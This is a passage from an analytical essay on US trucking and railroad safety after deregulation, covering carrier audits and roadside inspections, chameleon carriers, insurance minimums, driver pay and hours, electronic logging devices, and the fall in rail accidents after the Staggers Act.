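Moses and Savage estimated the effect of a second visit using answers from 233 firms that inspectors had visited twice. When they put the improved answers into their statistical model, it predicted 40 percent more accidents, because the model linked better answers on many questions to more accidents. They then kept only the questions where better answers were linked to fewer accidents, and the model predicted 30 percent fewer. That choice favors the program, and a separate estimate based on firms' overall ratings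 gave a drop of only 10 percent.

Even at the larger figure, national safety would have improved little, because unsatisfactory firms were about 5 percent of the sample and drove 6 percent of its miles. If all of them had improved, total accidents would have fallen by 1.8 percent. Moses and Savage could not detect a faster improvement in the national rate of fatal truck accidents after the program began.

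### Finding dangerous firms

Crash counts are a poor guide to which small carriers are dangerous. *Identifying Dangerous Trucking Firms* (Moses and Savage, 1996) combined audits with roadside inspections for 19,589 carriers and identified 518 that had failed the audit and also had poor roadside records. These firms had 1.15 serious crashes per million miles, twice the rate of the others.

Half of the 518 firms drove 63,000 miles a year or less. At their crash rate, a firm driving 63,000 miles a year would have a serious crash about once every 14 years, and about a 93 percent chance of having none in a given year. In the year before their audit, 442 of the 518 had no serious crash, so an inspector who waited for crashes would have missed most of the firms.

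Roadside records have a different weakness, because they depend on which trucks officers stop. Illinois officers told Moses and Savage that they chose about 60 percent of trucks at random and stopped the rest because something looked wrong. A well-kept fleet could have a bad record from a few unlucky stops, while a neglected one would be stopped repeatedly. Moses and Savage therefore counted a firm's record as poor only if officers stopped its trucks unusually often and also found more faults than average.

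The excess crashes at the 518 firms caused about 5 deaths and 50 serious injuries a year. The sample included about 8 percent of all trucking firms but nearly a third of interstate truck miles, so the industry-wide total may have been between 15 and 60 deaths a year. More than 4,000 people a year were dying in truck crashes at the time. Closing or reforming every such firm would have been worth doing, but it would barely have changed the national figures.

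By the late 1990s the government was combining its records in a similar way through its SafeStat system, which scored each carrier from 0 to 500. Carriers that scored above 225 were due for an immediate audit, and in early tests they had two and a half times the crash risk of carriers with a clean record.

GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* compared SafeStat's 2004 scores with later crashes and found that SafeStat was 83 percent better than random selection at finding high-risk carriers. A statistical model like the one Moses and Savage used in 1996 would have been about 9 percent better than SafeStat, because SafeStat's designers had chosen its weights by judgment. The Department of Transportation agreed that the model looked promising but worried that it would be more sensitive to errors in the crash data.

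### Were the programs worth their cost?

In their 1995 cost-benefit study, Moses and Savage concluded that audits were worth the money but that roadside inspections might not be. The table shows their estimates for one year's activity, in millions of 1992 dollars.

| | Audits | Roadside inspections, favorable assumptions | Roadside inspections, middle assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 1,371 | 220 | 152 |
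| Costs | 331 | 175 | 175 |
| Benefits per dollar of cost | 4.14 | 1.26 | 0.87 |

The estimate for audits starts with the 2,160 firms a year that received an unsatisfactory rating. About 91 percent had a better rating at the second visit, and the accident rates of those firms fell by an average of 43 percent. These improvements prevented an estimated 1,500 accidents in the first year. The gains were smaller later because some firms closed or got worse again. Carriers bore most of the cost, as they had to spend about 8 cents more per mile on safety.

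The 43 percent fall was observed, which makes it better evidence than the earlier prediction from audit answers, but the figure is probably too high. If inspectors visit a small firm because it had a crash, the firm's record will usually look better the next year even if nothing has changed. Moses and Savage reply that a small firm could not get an unsatisfactory rating from crashes alone, and that many such firms had not crashed at all. However, they calculated the fall only for firms whose rating had improved, and the accident rate was part of that rating. They also had no comparison group of similar firms that inspectors had not visited. Even if the true reduction was half as large, the benefits would still be more than twice the costs.

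The case for roadside inspections depends on how many crashes are due to bad brakes. Moses and Savage used 11 percent as their high estimate and 6 percent as their middle one. Government engineers had put the share as high as 35 percent, but they included every crash in which a truck hit the vehicle ahead or could not stop in time. Many of those drivers were going too fast or following too closely. If the engineers were right, the benefits of inspections would be about 2.4 times the costs.

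Truckers bore most of the cost of roadside inspections through delays. A typical inspection took about half an hour, and a driver who had to wait for a mechanic could lose three hours. Moses and Savage recommended shorter inspections at less predictable places, with more attention to the driver, provided that penalties for driving too long became more severe. They also wanted to move money from roadside inspections to audits, but Savage wrote in *Empirical Research on Truck Safety* that the government was doing the reverse.

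Enforcement may also improve safety at firms that are never audited or inspected. Using national data, Moses and Savage found that by 1992 the fatal accident rate of tractor-trailers was 8 to 12 percent lower than they would have expected without the extra spending on enforcement. The direct effects of audits and inspections could account for only about 4 percentage points. Deterrence might explain the rest, but so might the single commercial license and other safety laws introduced in the same years. Moses and Savage thought it more plausible that deterrence added a quarter of the direct effect, which would bring the total reduction to about 5 percent.

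That is roughly twice the 2.4 percent that first-year firms might have added to the accident rate, but it came too late to protect the public from the first wave of entrants. Savage concludes that stronger oversight can prevent a decline in safety after deregulation. The American record is consistent with this, but deaths per mile fell in the first half of the 1980s with very little of that oversight in place. The simplest explanation is that new firms made up too little of the traffic to have much effect on the national death rate.

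### Carriers that reopen under a new name

All of these methods depend on a carrier keeping the same identity. Regulators call a firm a "chameleon carrier" if it closes, often after violations or an order to stop operating, and reopens under a new name with a clean record. The U.S. Department of Transportation admits that its old registration system made this easy. An applicant needed only a name, an email address and a physical address, and the government kept its records in five or six unconnected systems.

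Carriers with unsatisfactory ratings had a strong financial incentive to register again as new companies. In the early 1990s, the average firm with such a rating drove 258,000 miles a year, so at 8 cents a mile it would have had to spend about $20,000 a year to improve. Registering again cost far less. A carrier that started over would lose its reputation with customers, and some large shippers hired only carriers with a satisfactory rating. But a firm that hauled general freight for customers who didn't know it had little reputation to lose.

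Chameleon carriers also make the figures for new firms harder to interpret, because their experienced owners appear in the records as beginners. Some of the danger researchers attribute to inexperience may therefore come from old firms with bad habits. If so, training new owners would help less than the learning curve suggests, and checking their identities would help more.

Federal rules now put a new interstate carrier on probation for 18 months, and FMCSA is supposed to audit a new freight carrier within its first 12 months. A carrier automatically fails the audit for certain serious violations, such as operating without the required insurance. If new firms are most dangerous at the start, an audit near the end of the first year would come after the riskiest period.

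An owner can legally close one trucking company and open another. FMCSA forbids doing so to escape an order, a penalty or a bad safety record, but an owner's motive is hard to prove. Benesch's *Chameleon Carriers* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, reports that the agency has signaled it will enforce this existing rule more often.

On February 20, 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also announced planned rules, including stricter tests for commercial licenses and a new system for verifying carriers' identities, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Rule Proposals Target Chameleon Carriers, CDL Training*. Driving schools would no longer be able to certify themselves. Overdrive's *FMCSA announces rapid actions to shut down ‘chameleon carriers,’ CDL mills* (2026) adds that carriers must have a real office where officials can inspect their records within 48 hours. FMCSA also promised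 roadside campaigns at unpredictable times, much as Moses and Savage advised thirty years earlier.

Past reforms of this kind have moved slowly. In January 2017 FMCSA indefinitely suspended a single registration system for carriers that were already registered, and in 2026 it was still planning to propose new procedures for granting and revoking registration.

Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *House Bill Seeks Crackdown on ‘Chameleon Carriers’* (2026) describes a bill to strengthen federal oversight of registration. By June, a House highway bill also included a provision on chameleon carriers, according to her *Lawmakers attempt to show chameleon carriers’ true colors* (2026).

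### What the insurance minimum is worth now

A carrier that changes its name still has to buy insurance, so an insurer has a reason to find out who owns it. That reason is stronger when the insurer would have to pay more after a crash. The minimum coverage for ordinary freight is still $750,000, the amount Congress chose in 1980. Consumer prices have roughly quadrupled since then, so keeping the minimum's original value would take about $3 million.

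The minimum insurance cover was already low for fatal crashes in the 1990s. Most truck accidents kill nobody, and Moses and Savage estimated in a 1995 study that the average accident cost about $118,000 in 1992 prices. But they valued a single death at $2.8 million, almost four times the minimum. Many carriers buy more cover than the law requires, often because their customers insist on it, so the minimum matters most for carriers whose customers do not.

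Inflation could weaken the effect of a fixed insurance minimum, as the hypothetical carrier from the earlier discussion of bankruptcy shows. The carrier has $100,000 in assets, and a serious crash does $1,000,000 of harm. With the minimum $750,000 of insurance, the carrier and its insurer together bear $850,000 of the loss. If the insurer bases the premium on how careful the carrier is, the carrier chooses a crash risk of about 0.0024 per truck per year. If prices then quadruple, and the carrier's assets and the harm from a crash rise in step but the minimum does not, the two together bear only about $288,000 in the original dollars. The carrier then chooses a risk of about 0.0070, almost three times as high.

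## Did lower driver pay and longer hours cost safety?

Truck drivers' real pay fell by about 14 percent in the five years after the Motor Carrier Act, and several researchers have linked low pay to more crashes. Critics of deregulation argue that cheaper freight led drivers to work longer for less money and take more risks on the road. The link between pay and crashes is plausible, but nobody has shown that the fall in pay after 1980 caused many crashes.

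### The fall in pay

According to Moses and Savage, real wages in trucking rose by half a percent a year from 1970 to 1980 and then fell by 3 percent a year from 1980 to 1985. They consider lower wages one reason shippers paid less. Under ICC regulation, a carrier could agree to a generous union contract and expect the agency to approve higher prices to cover it. Once non-union firms could enter and charge less, carriers could no longer rely on higher prices to cover such contracts.

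In *Truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance*, Ryley and Belzer (2024) describe trucking in the mid-twentieth century as one of the best-paid blue-collar jobs in the country, and blame deregulation and the decline of unions for the change since then. Michael Belzer, a Wayne State University economist who wrote *Sweatshops on Wheels*, has made this argument for more than twenty years. In *The Economics of Long Work Hours*, a set of slides for a government-sponsored committee, Belzer (2023) notes that almost all the employee drivers in a 2010 federal survey of long-haul truckers were non-union.

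Whether the pay cut affected safety depends partly on why wages had been high. If unions had captured a share of the profits that regulation protected, the same people might have kept driving in the same way for less. Ryley and Belzer cite research by Hirsch and colleagues (1998) suggesting that most of the extra pay rewarded skill and experience. If so, cutting it would have pushed better drivers into other jobs.

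### Pay by the mile and the limits on hours

Almost all long-distance drivers who haul full truckloads earn their pay by the mile or by the load. For a driver paid by the mile,

weekly pay = rate per mile × average speed × hours of driving

If the rate falls, drivers can make up the loss only by driving longer or faster. Waiting at a warehouse adds nothing to their pay. In a 1997 University of Michigan survey that Belzer uses, 55 percent of drivers got no pay for loading and unloading, and 70 percent got none for waiting and other work. The 2010 survey found about 10 hours of unpaid work a week.

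Federal rules let a trucker drive for up to 11 hours in a shift of up to 14, and Belzer takes 60 hours as the legal limit on work in a week. Waiting uses up the 14 hours, so a long delay can leave a driver with fewer paid miles. To save weekly hours for driving, he can record the wait as time off. The Department of Transportation allows this if the carrier has relieved him of responsibility for the truck and its load and he is free to do as he likes. The Department of Labor would often count the same wait as work. A driver who records 10 hours of waiting as time off can work 70 hours in a week and record only 60. The carrier has little reason to object, because federal overtime law does not cover most of these drivers.

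Long hours seem dangerous. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024), a review that Congress ordered, describes a study of drivers' logs and crashes by Jovanis and colleagues. Truckload drivers' crash risk showed no upward trend until the eleventh hour of driving, when it tripled. Blanco and colleagues put cameras and sensors in trucks and found that crashes, near-crashes and similar errors became more likely as drivers' total working time increased, including non-driving work.

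Low pay may also encourage drivers to break the limits on hours. In a 1992 survey of 1,249 long-haul drivers by Braver and colleagues, about three quarters admitted they regularly did so. The odds of doing so were about 20 percent lower among drivers who earned at least 31 cents a mile than among those who earned 21 cents or less, a modest difference for such a large gap in pay.

### The J.B. Hunt raise

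The best-known evidence on pay and crashes comes from J.B. Hunt, one of the largest truckload carriers. In the mid-1990s its driver turnover was 96 percent, and it usually hired beginners, trained them and paid them little. In February 1997 it raised pay by an average of 39.1 percent. It also closed its training schools and started hiring experienced drivers.

Rodriguez, Rocha and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Truck Driver Wages and Working Conditions on Highway Safety*, used the company's records on 11,540 drivers, so the results don't depend on drivers' memories. The records cover 13 months before the company announced the raise and 13 months after it took effect. Drivers with higher pay had fewer crashes, and so did drivers who got a raise. In an earlier analysis of the same company, Belzer and his coauthors linked the higher pay to about 50 percent fewer crashes, including minor ones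 that did as little as $200 of damage.

Most of that effect seems to come from hiring. Belzer reports that drivers whose first recorded pay was 10 percent higher were 34 percent less likely to crash, while a 10 percent raise for a driver already at the company was associated with a 6 percent lower crash risk. If each additional 10 percent had the same effect, the full raise would have cut an existing driver's crash risk by about a fifth.

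A carrier can hire safe drivers away from its rivals, but the rivals must then rely on the drivers who are left. A pay raise at every carrier would reduce crashes only if it made drivers more careful, kept them long enough to gain experience, or drew safer people into trucking from other work. The 34 percent figure is therefore a much better guide to what one company can achieve than to what would happen across the whole industry.

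There is some evidence that drivers became more careful. Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer (2006), in *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety*, found that crashes fell among drivers who had worked under both pay scales, after controlling for their experience before and after joining the company. Economists would expect this, since a driver who earns more than he could elsewhere has more to lose if he loses his job over a crash. Higher pay also led drivers to stay, but this reduced crashes only by keeping older and more experienced people.

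The National Academies committee was not convinced that the raise itself made drivers safer. The main analysis from 2002 lacked data on the experience of drivers whom J.B. Hunt had hired before the announcement, a problem largely resolved in the 2006 analysis. But J.B. Hunt had also said it would keep only the safest of its existing drivers, so those who remained could look safer than the old workforce even if none of them had changed. The company may have changed other policies too, and the researchers had no similar company without a raise to compare it with.

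Belzer also argues that the raise was good business. By his calculation, hiring a better-paid, experienced driver returned 285 percent on the company's investment, while hiring a low-paid beginner lost 25 percent. If the gap were that large, other carriers should have quickly copied J.B. Hunt. Rodriguez and colleagues speculated that they didn't because they did not expect the savings from safer driving to cover the higher pay. Another explanation is that experienced drivers were scarce. The first carrier to bid for them could profit, but if all carriers had bid, pay would have risen until the advantage disappeared.

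### Would better pay shorten the working week?

Belzer thinks drivers work until they can pay their bills, so that a high enough rate would lead them to cut their hours. He and Sedo tested this with 233 drivers from the Michigan survey, who worked an average of 64.5 hours a week. They first estimated each driver's rate from traits such as experience, union membership and the size of the company, and then related that estimate to weekly hours. With w as the rate in dollars per mile, the part of their equation that concerns pay is

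hours = constant + 776.75w − 1266.30w²

The constant stands for everything else about the driver and the job. Predicted hours peak at 69.8 a week when w is 776.75 / (2 × 1266.30), or 30.7 cents a mile. They fall to 60 a week at just over 39 cents a mile, which Belzer calls the "safe rate" and puts at 74 cents in 2022 dollars.

The model gives weak support for a precise safe rate. The drivers earned 28.6 cents on average, which is below the rate at which predicted hours peak, so a small raise would slightly lengthen the average driver's predicted week. The safe rate is also far above what most of them earned. The statistics Belzer reports imply a standard deviation of about 3.4 cents for the estimated rates, so the safe rate is more than three standard deviations above the average. The equation explains only 16 percent of the variation in hours.

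The J.B. Hunt results don't fit this theory easily either. Belzer reports that the better-paid, experienced drivers there covered 16 percent more miles a month than the beginners. The extra miles are not a sign that these drivers traded income for rest, though they may have worked fewer hours by waiting less or planning better.

### Pay and crashes at other companies

Ryley and Belzer tested the link between pay and crashes on a much larger scale. They compared local pay with crashes from January 2021 to January 2023 for about 88,000 carriers that operate within a single state. They had no figures for what each carrier paid, so they divided the median income of truck drivers in the area by the median household income in the carrier's county. A 10 percent higher ratio was associated with about 2 percent fewer crashes, after controlling for mileage, fleet size, state, and federal safety scores.

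The ratio can also be high because a county's other residents are poor. Many poor counties are rural and have light traffic, and the model doesn't control for how urban a county is, so some of the 2 percent could come from lighter traffic. But local averages are a crude measure of what a particular carrier pays, which could cause the model to understate a real effect.

Other estimates differ in size and sometimes in direction. Land Line, a magazine for owner-operators, reports that another paper by Belzer, on carriers operating within single states, found 3 percent fewer crashes for every 1 percent more pay, about fifteen times the effect Ryley and Belzer found. A 1998 survey of mostly large carriers linked higher mileage rates to fewer crashes. When Ryley and Belzer repeated the analysis with 2018 data, they found that higher rates went with more crashes among carriers that paid above the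 average. They suspected that some of these carriers paid more per mile to make up for unpaid waiting time, but they could not measure that time.

The method of pay could matter as much as the amount. Monaco and Williams (2000) found that drivers in the Michigan survey paid by the hour were about 10 percent less likely to have crashed than those paid by the mile. But hourly drivers are more likely to follow regular routes and sleep at home, which could explain the difference.

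### What the National Academies could not determine

This problem affects nearly all the research on how truckers are paid. In 2024, it led the National Academies committee to judge the evidence ["insufficient to determine"]() whether pay methods and working conditions affect the safety of long-distance truckload drivers.

The National Academies committee explained that nearly all of these carriers pay by the mile or the load, so there are hardly any that pay differently to compare them with. Drivers paid by the hour mostly do a different kind of trucking.

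A trial that randomly assigned similar drivers to hourly or mileage pay could test whether the pay method affects safety, but nobody has run one. There are also no public data on what individual carriers pay. The committee warned against drawing conclusions about drivers from company averages. Carriers with higher average pay may have fewer crashes even if their best-paid drivers are no safer than their other drivers.

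*Truck driver pay study falls flat*, an opinion piece in Land Line, called the study "a dud". But the committee did not find that pay is irrelevant. It also concluded that a carrier becomes less competitive if its pay and schedules differ too much from the norm. If so, competition could preserve a risky way of paying drivers and also prevent researchers from measuring the risk.

The National Academies committee's own analysis shows why crashes are a better test of safety than rule violations. The committee studied 1,365 carriers with at least 100 trucks over 14 years. It had no data on pay, but it could compare fleets of employees with fleets of owner-operators, who have stronger reasons to keep driving. Fleets made up entirely of owner-operators had 32 percent more hours violations and 27 percent more maintenance violations, but about 5 percent fewer injury crashes and no difference in their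 rate of fatal crashes. Owner-operators may have more experience or drive on safer routes.

Changes in the law might provide better evidence. Australia set up a tribunal in 2012 to ensure safe pay rates in road transport, and a later government abolished it in 2016. Ryley and Belzer, citing Rawling (2019), write that more people died in truck crashes as a result. A rise in deaths after the repeal could also have other causes. South Korea set minimum rates for container and cement trucks, about 6 percent of its commercial freight vehicles, and let the rates expire at the end of 2022.

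### Injuries to drivers

At the 1987 Northwestern conference, Viscusi reported that injuries and illnesses among trucking employees had not become more common after deregulation. In *Transportation Employee Injuries Since Economic Deregulation*, Savage later compared federal figures for 1973–2001 with the trend for similar jobs in manufacturing. He found that injury rates in trucking had stayed very stable, with no sign of an effect from deregulation. On the railroads, safety at work had been getting worse before deregulation and improved markedly afterward.

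This is strong evidence against a large rise in danger per hour of work, but it doesn't address all of the critics' case. The federal rates are based on hours worked. If a driver's week grows from 50 to 65 hours and each hour is as risky as before, he will suffer 30 percent more injuries a year while the rate stays the same. The figures also come from employers, so they miss self-employed owner-operators. Many injuries happen while drivers are loading or climbing down from the cab, so a change in crash injuries could be hard to see in the total.

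### When electronic logs enforced the limits

For decades drivers recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. In December 2017 the government began requiring most trucks to carry an electronic logging device, which records when the truck is moving. Strict enforcement began in April 2018. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

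Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested this prediction with four million roadside inspections and federal crash records from January 2017 to September 2018. According to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, they used eight large carriers as a comparison group because these had installed the devices years earlier. Drivers did obey the limits more often. Supply Chain Dive reports that the share of inspections finding an hours violation fell from 6 percent to 2.5 percent.

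Crashes did not fall after the electronic logging device mandate. At carriers with a single truck, hours violations dropped by 43 percent, but unsafe driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26 percent. Accidents rose by 11.6 percent among independent owner-operators and by 9 percent at carriers with two to 20 trucks, according to the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*.

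This may be because drivers are paid by the mile. A driver who used to cover 3,300 miles in 66 hours averaged 50 miles an hour. If the device holds him to 60 hours, he has to average 55 to earn the same money. Enforcing the hours limit without changing how drivers are paid can therefore shift the risk from long hours to faster driving.

The results cover only the first five months of strict enforcement, so drivers and dispatchers may have adjusted later. The reported increases are also in accident counts, which would rise if small carriers hauled more freight that year. The study is better evidence that the devices did not quickly reduce crashes than that they increased them. A comparison with hourly drivers would help, since they had much less reason to speed up.

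### From low pay to deregulation

Low pay raises crash risk if drivers would crash less when paid more, or if better pay would attract safer people to trucking. Blaming deregulation also requires showing that it caused much of the fall in pay and that the added risk outweighed gains such as safer routes. The fall in pay may have had other causes, since it happened during a period that included a deep recession, and unions were also losing members in industries that Congress had not deregulated.

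The pay studies give a rough idea of how many extra crashes a 14 percent pay cut might cause. The table assumes that the same proportional change in pay always has the same proportional effect on crashes.

| Estimate | Fewer crashes with 10 percent more pay | More crashes with 14 percent less pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ryley and Belzer, local relative pay | 2 percent | 3 percent |
| J.B. Hunt, raise for existing drivers | 6 percent | 10 percent |
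| Belzer, as reported by Land Line | 25 percent | 59 percent |
| J.B. Hunt, first recorded pay | 34 percent | 94 percent |

The two largest estimates are very hard to reconcile with the 15 percent fall in the national rate of fatal accidents between 1978 and 1983–85. If lower pay had added 94 percent to the rate, other changes would have had to cut it by 56 percent in about six years. The two smaller estimates are believable, because an increase of 3 to 10 percent could easily have been offset by the other improvements of those years. Deregulation would be responsible for that increase only to the extent that it caused the pay cut.

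The evidence that hours grew longer is less complete. Belzer relies on surveys from 1997 and 2010, which show that drivers worked very long weeks under deregulation but not that their weeks had grown since the 1970s. States could still regulate prices and routes for trucking within their borders until Congress stopped them in 1994. Researchers may be able to test both parts of the argument by comparing drivers' pay, hours and crashes in states that kept control with those in states that had already given it up.

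## How did railroad accidents fall after the Staggers Act?

US railroads had about a quarter as many accidents per train-mile in 2002 as in 1978, the worst year. The rate began falling two years before the Staggers Act, but about half of the decline came between 1980 and 1985, when railroads were rebuilding their main lines, closing lines they did not need and sorting fewer cars in yards. Deaths fell much less, because better track does little to protect the trespassers and motorists who are most of the victims.

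### Worn track and heavier cars

In the 1960s and 1970s, many railroads that were short of money put off replacing rails and ties. They were also introducing heavier freight cars, which put more stress on the old rails. Savage reports that railroad safety improved for decades until the mid-1960s, then began to worsen, with a sharp rise in derailments from broken rails.

Derailments also worried the public more because trains were carrying more dangerous cargo, including flammable liquids, liquefied gases and corrosive chemicals. In 1969 tank cars ruptured in a series of accidents, with disastrous results for people living beside the tracks. Congress passed the Federal Railroad Safety Act the next year, but the tracks kept decaying. Between 1975 and 1978, the rate of accidents caused by track defects rose by two thirds.

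Heavy cars seem to have been dangerous mainly because the track was weak, since accidents fell steeply even as cars got heavier. According to GAO's *Rail Transportation* (1997), the average trainload on large railroads grew from 1,954 tons in 1976 to 2,870 tons in 1995, while the number of cars per train did not increase. Stronger wheel assemblies also let railroads raise the maximum weight of a loaded car from 263,000 to 315,000 pounds.

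### The accident record

The table shows train accidents other than those at road crossings. The figures come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Railroad System Safety and Property Damage Data* (2012), except the 1978 accident count, which is from the bureau's *Train Accidents and Fatalities*. The 1978 mileage is an estimate, about halfway between the totals for 1976 and 1980.

| Year | Accidents | Train-miles (millions) | Accidents per million train-miles |
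|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 8,041 | 755 | 10.7 |
| 1978 | 10,991 | about 750 | about 14.7 |
| 1980 | 8,205 | 718 | 11.4 |
| 1985 | 3,275 | 571 | 5.7 |
| 1990 | 2,879 | 609 | 4.7 |
| 1995 | 2,459 | 670 | 3.7 |
| 2002 | 2,738 | 729 | 3.8 |
| 2004 | 3,310 | 769 | 4.3 |

The damage threshold for counting an accident was $6,600 in 1998. The table starts in 1975 because the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) overhauled its reporting rules that January and warned that its crossing figures for 1975 were not comparable with earlier ones. The number of people recorded as injured on the railroads rose from 17,934 in 1970 to 50,138 in 1975, probably more because of the new rules than because of any new danger.

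The number of accidents fell by 25 percent between 1978 and 1980, before the Staggers Act could have had much effect. The accident rate fell by about 12 percent a year over those two years and by about 13 percent a year over the next five, so the pace of decline did not clearly change when the law took effect. But two years are too few to establish a trend, and the rate probably would not have kept falling that fast without some new cause, since the easiest repairs usually come first.

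The improvement slowed after the mid-1980s, and the rate rose by 17 percent between 1995 and 2004. The Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade group, reports in *FRA Data Confirm Freight Rail Achieved Record Safety Performance in 2025* (2026) that the accident rate fell by 14 percent in 2025, to about 40 percent below its 2005 level. If the 2005 rate was close to the 2004 rate, the 2025 rate was about 2.6, less than a fifth of the 1978 peak.

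The recent record looks better when measured from 2005, because the accident rate had been rising just before then. Since 1995, the rate has fallen only about 30 percent. Based on the association's figures, about a quarter of the improvement since 2005 came in 2025 alone, and that gain may not last. The Congressional Research Service's *Freight Rail Safety Issues in the 119th Congress* (2025) notes that some measures of safety began to worsen in the late 2010s, when large railroads were also cutting staff and running longer trains.

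### More money for fewer miles of track

The largest railroads' inflation-adjusted capital spending per mile of track rose considerably from 1982. Savage calls this increase the immediate cause of the fall in track-caused accidents during the 1980s, although railroads and safety regulators disagree about why the railroads spent more. By about 2002, the rate of track-caused accidents was a quarter of its 1978 level.

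The industry's supporters often cite much larger sums. *Impact of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980* puts spending on capital improvements and maintenance at $364 billion between 1980 and 2002, or about $16 billion a year. The Association of American Railroads' *What Is the Staggers Rail Act of 1980?* gives $865 billion for 1980 to 2025. These totals include locomotives, freight cars and routine repairs. Neither comes with a figure for the years before 1980, so they do not show that spending rose. Savage's figures are better evidence because they cover track alone and show when the increase began.

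The largest railroads also closed and sold lines, cutting their track from 304,100 miles in 1976 to 180,419 in 1995. With the same maintenance budget, they could spend 69 percent more on each remaining mile. According to the railroads' trade association, most of the track they gave up was little used and expensive to maintain.

Closing neglected track can raise a railroad's average spending per mile even if it spends no more on the track it keeps. Suppose a railroad spends $1 million a year on 100 miles of main line and nothing on 50 miles of decaying branch line. Its average is about $6,700 a mile. If it closes the branch and spends the same amount on the main line, the average rises to $10,000. Some of the increase that Savage found could therefore come from such closures. Closing the branch would still prevent accidents there, but it would not make the main line safer.

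When a large railroad sold a line instead of closing it, the buyer was usually a small railroad that kept running trains, and the national figures include small railroads' accidents. A sale could therefore improve the large railroad's own record without reducing the national total, unless the new owner took better care of the track.

If new rails and equipment reduced accidents, then accidents caused by worn track or failed equipment should have fallen faster than those caused by human error. GAO calculated the average yearly decline in each kind of accident per million train-miles.

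| Cause of accident | Yearly fall, 1976–87 | Yearly fall, 1987–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed equipment | 11 percent | 6 percent |
| Track or signal defects | 10 percent | 2 percent |
| Human error | 6 percent | 0 percent |
| All accidents | 9 percent | 2 percent |

Accidents from physical causes fell fastest. Based on the rates in the table, the combined rate of accidents from track, signal and equipment faults fell by about 70 percent over the eleven years to 1987. Accidents from human error fell too, by about half, and new rails cannot explain that drop. Union officials told GAO that managers blame the crew whenever they can, so the human-error category may include some accidents that bad track caused.

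The unions also doubted that the new spending had made up for the loss of maintenance workers. The largest railroads had 29 track and structures workers per 100 miles of track in 1976 but only 22 in 1995, even though each mile carried more freight. Machines had replaced much of the labor, but the unions said the machines were less useful for daily upkeep than for large renewal projects. FRA inspectors had seen one large railroad's track decline from well above the federal standard to the bare minimum. Railroad managers replied that any such problem would show up in the accident figures. Accidents from track and signal defects were still declining in 1995, though only by about 2 percent a year. Because worn track can take years to cause an accident, these figures may not yet have shown the effects of reduced maintenance.

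### Less switching

In traditional rail service, a freight car passes through several yards between the shipper and the customer. At each yard, workers uncouple the car and push it onto another track to join a new train. Each of these moves adds a risk of collision or derailment. Unit trains avoid this sorting.

Railroads increasingly moved freight in unit trains from the late 1970s. According to Savage, yard and switching work fell from 30 percent of train-miles in the mid-1970s to about 11 percent in the early 2000s. Applied to total mileage, those shares imply that switching fell from about 225 million miles in 1975 to 80 million in 2002, while trains on other track ran about 120 million more miles.

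Savage's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this change reduced accidents. As mentioned earlier, yards and sidings had about 60 percent of derailments and 70 percent of collisions. Derailments are much more common, so 60 percent is a fair figure for all accidents. If the overall accident rate in 2002 is 1, then:

- yard and switching miles: 0.60/0.11 = 5.45
- all other miles: 0.40/0.89 = 0.45

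A mile of switching was about twelve times as likely to produce an accident as any other mile. With the same risks but the mid-1970s amount of switching, the overall rate would have been

0.30 × 5.45 + 0.70 × 0.45 = 1.95

Less switching could have cut the accident rate from 1.95 to 1, a fall of about 49 percent, even if no track had become safer. The actual rate fell from about 4 to 1, so better track, better equipment and other changes would have had to roughly halve the rate as well.

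How much of the fall less switching explains depends on when yards had 60 percent of the accidents. If they already did in the mid-1970s, when they had 30 percent of the mileage, a switching mile was only three and a half times as risky as any other. Cutting switching's share of mileage to 11 percent would then have lowered the overall accident rate by just 27 percent, and other changes would have had to lower the remaining rate by two thirds. Savage wrote about the yard share of accidents in the present tense in 2003, which favors the larger estimate of switching's effect. Less switching explains a substantial part of the fall on either assumption, but it leaves most of the fall to other causes if the 60 percent figure dates from the mid-1970s, and about half if it dates from 2003.

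Less switching reduced accidents more than it reduced harm, because trains in yards move slowly and most yard accidents are minor. Insurance Journal (2024) reports the railroads' claim that about two thirds of derailments still happen at slow speed in yards and do no significant damage. In 2023 there were nearly three derailments a day, but only 53 that year did more than $1 million of damage.

Railroads may also have done less switching because they lost manufactured goods to trucks. These goods often travel in single cars that need sorting, so losing them would reduce yard accidents but move the risk to the highway. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the decline in switching came from lost traffic.

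### Who was safer?

Train accidents kill few people. Collisions and derailments away from crossings killed 61 people in 1978 and 8 in 1985. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Train Fatalities, Injuries, and Accidents by Type of Accident* lists 5 deaths for 2014, but a single disaster can change the total, and there were 67 deaths in 1993. The fall in accidents therefore could not have prevented many deaths a year.

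Far more people die when a train hits them or their vehicle. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Railroad and Grade-Crossing Fatalities by Victim Class* shows how fatalities differed among the main groups. The few employees who died at crossings appear in two columns.

| Year | Employees on duty | All deaths at road crossings | Trespassers away from crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 97 | 833 | 457 |
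| 1985 | 46 | 582 | 391 |
| 1995 | 34 | 579 | 494 |
| 2005 | 25 | 359 | 458 |
| 2015 | 11 | 236 | 465 |

#### Employees

Railroad workers gained the most, but much of the fall in their deaths came from job cuts. Deaths on duty fell by 65 percent between 1980 and 1995. GAO reports that hours worked across the industry fell by 52 percent between 1976 and 1995. If the entire drop in hours came after 1980, deaths per hour worked fell by about 27 percent. If some of it came earlier, they fell by more.

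Injuries show a clearer improvement. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Railroad and Grade-Crossing Injured Persons by Victim Class* lists 56,331 employees injured on duty in 1980 and 10,777 in 1995. By the same calculation, injuries per hour worked fell by at least 60 percent. However, these counts come from employers' own reports.

The death rate per hour rose during the 1960s and began to fall again in 1973, seven years before the Staggers Act. By about 2002, it was half its 1973 level.

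#### People near the track

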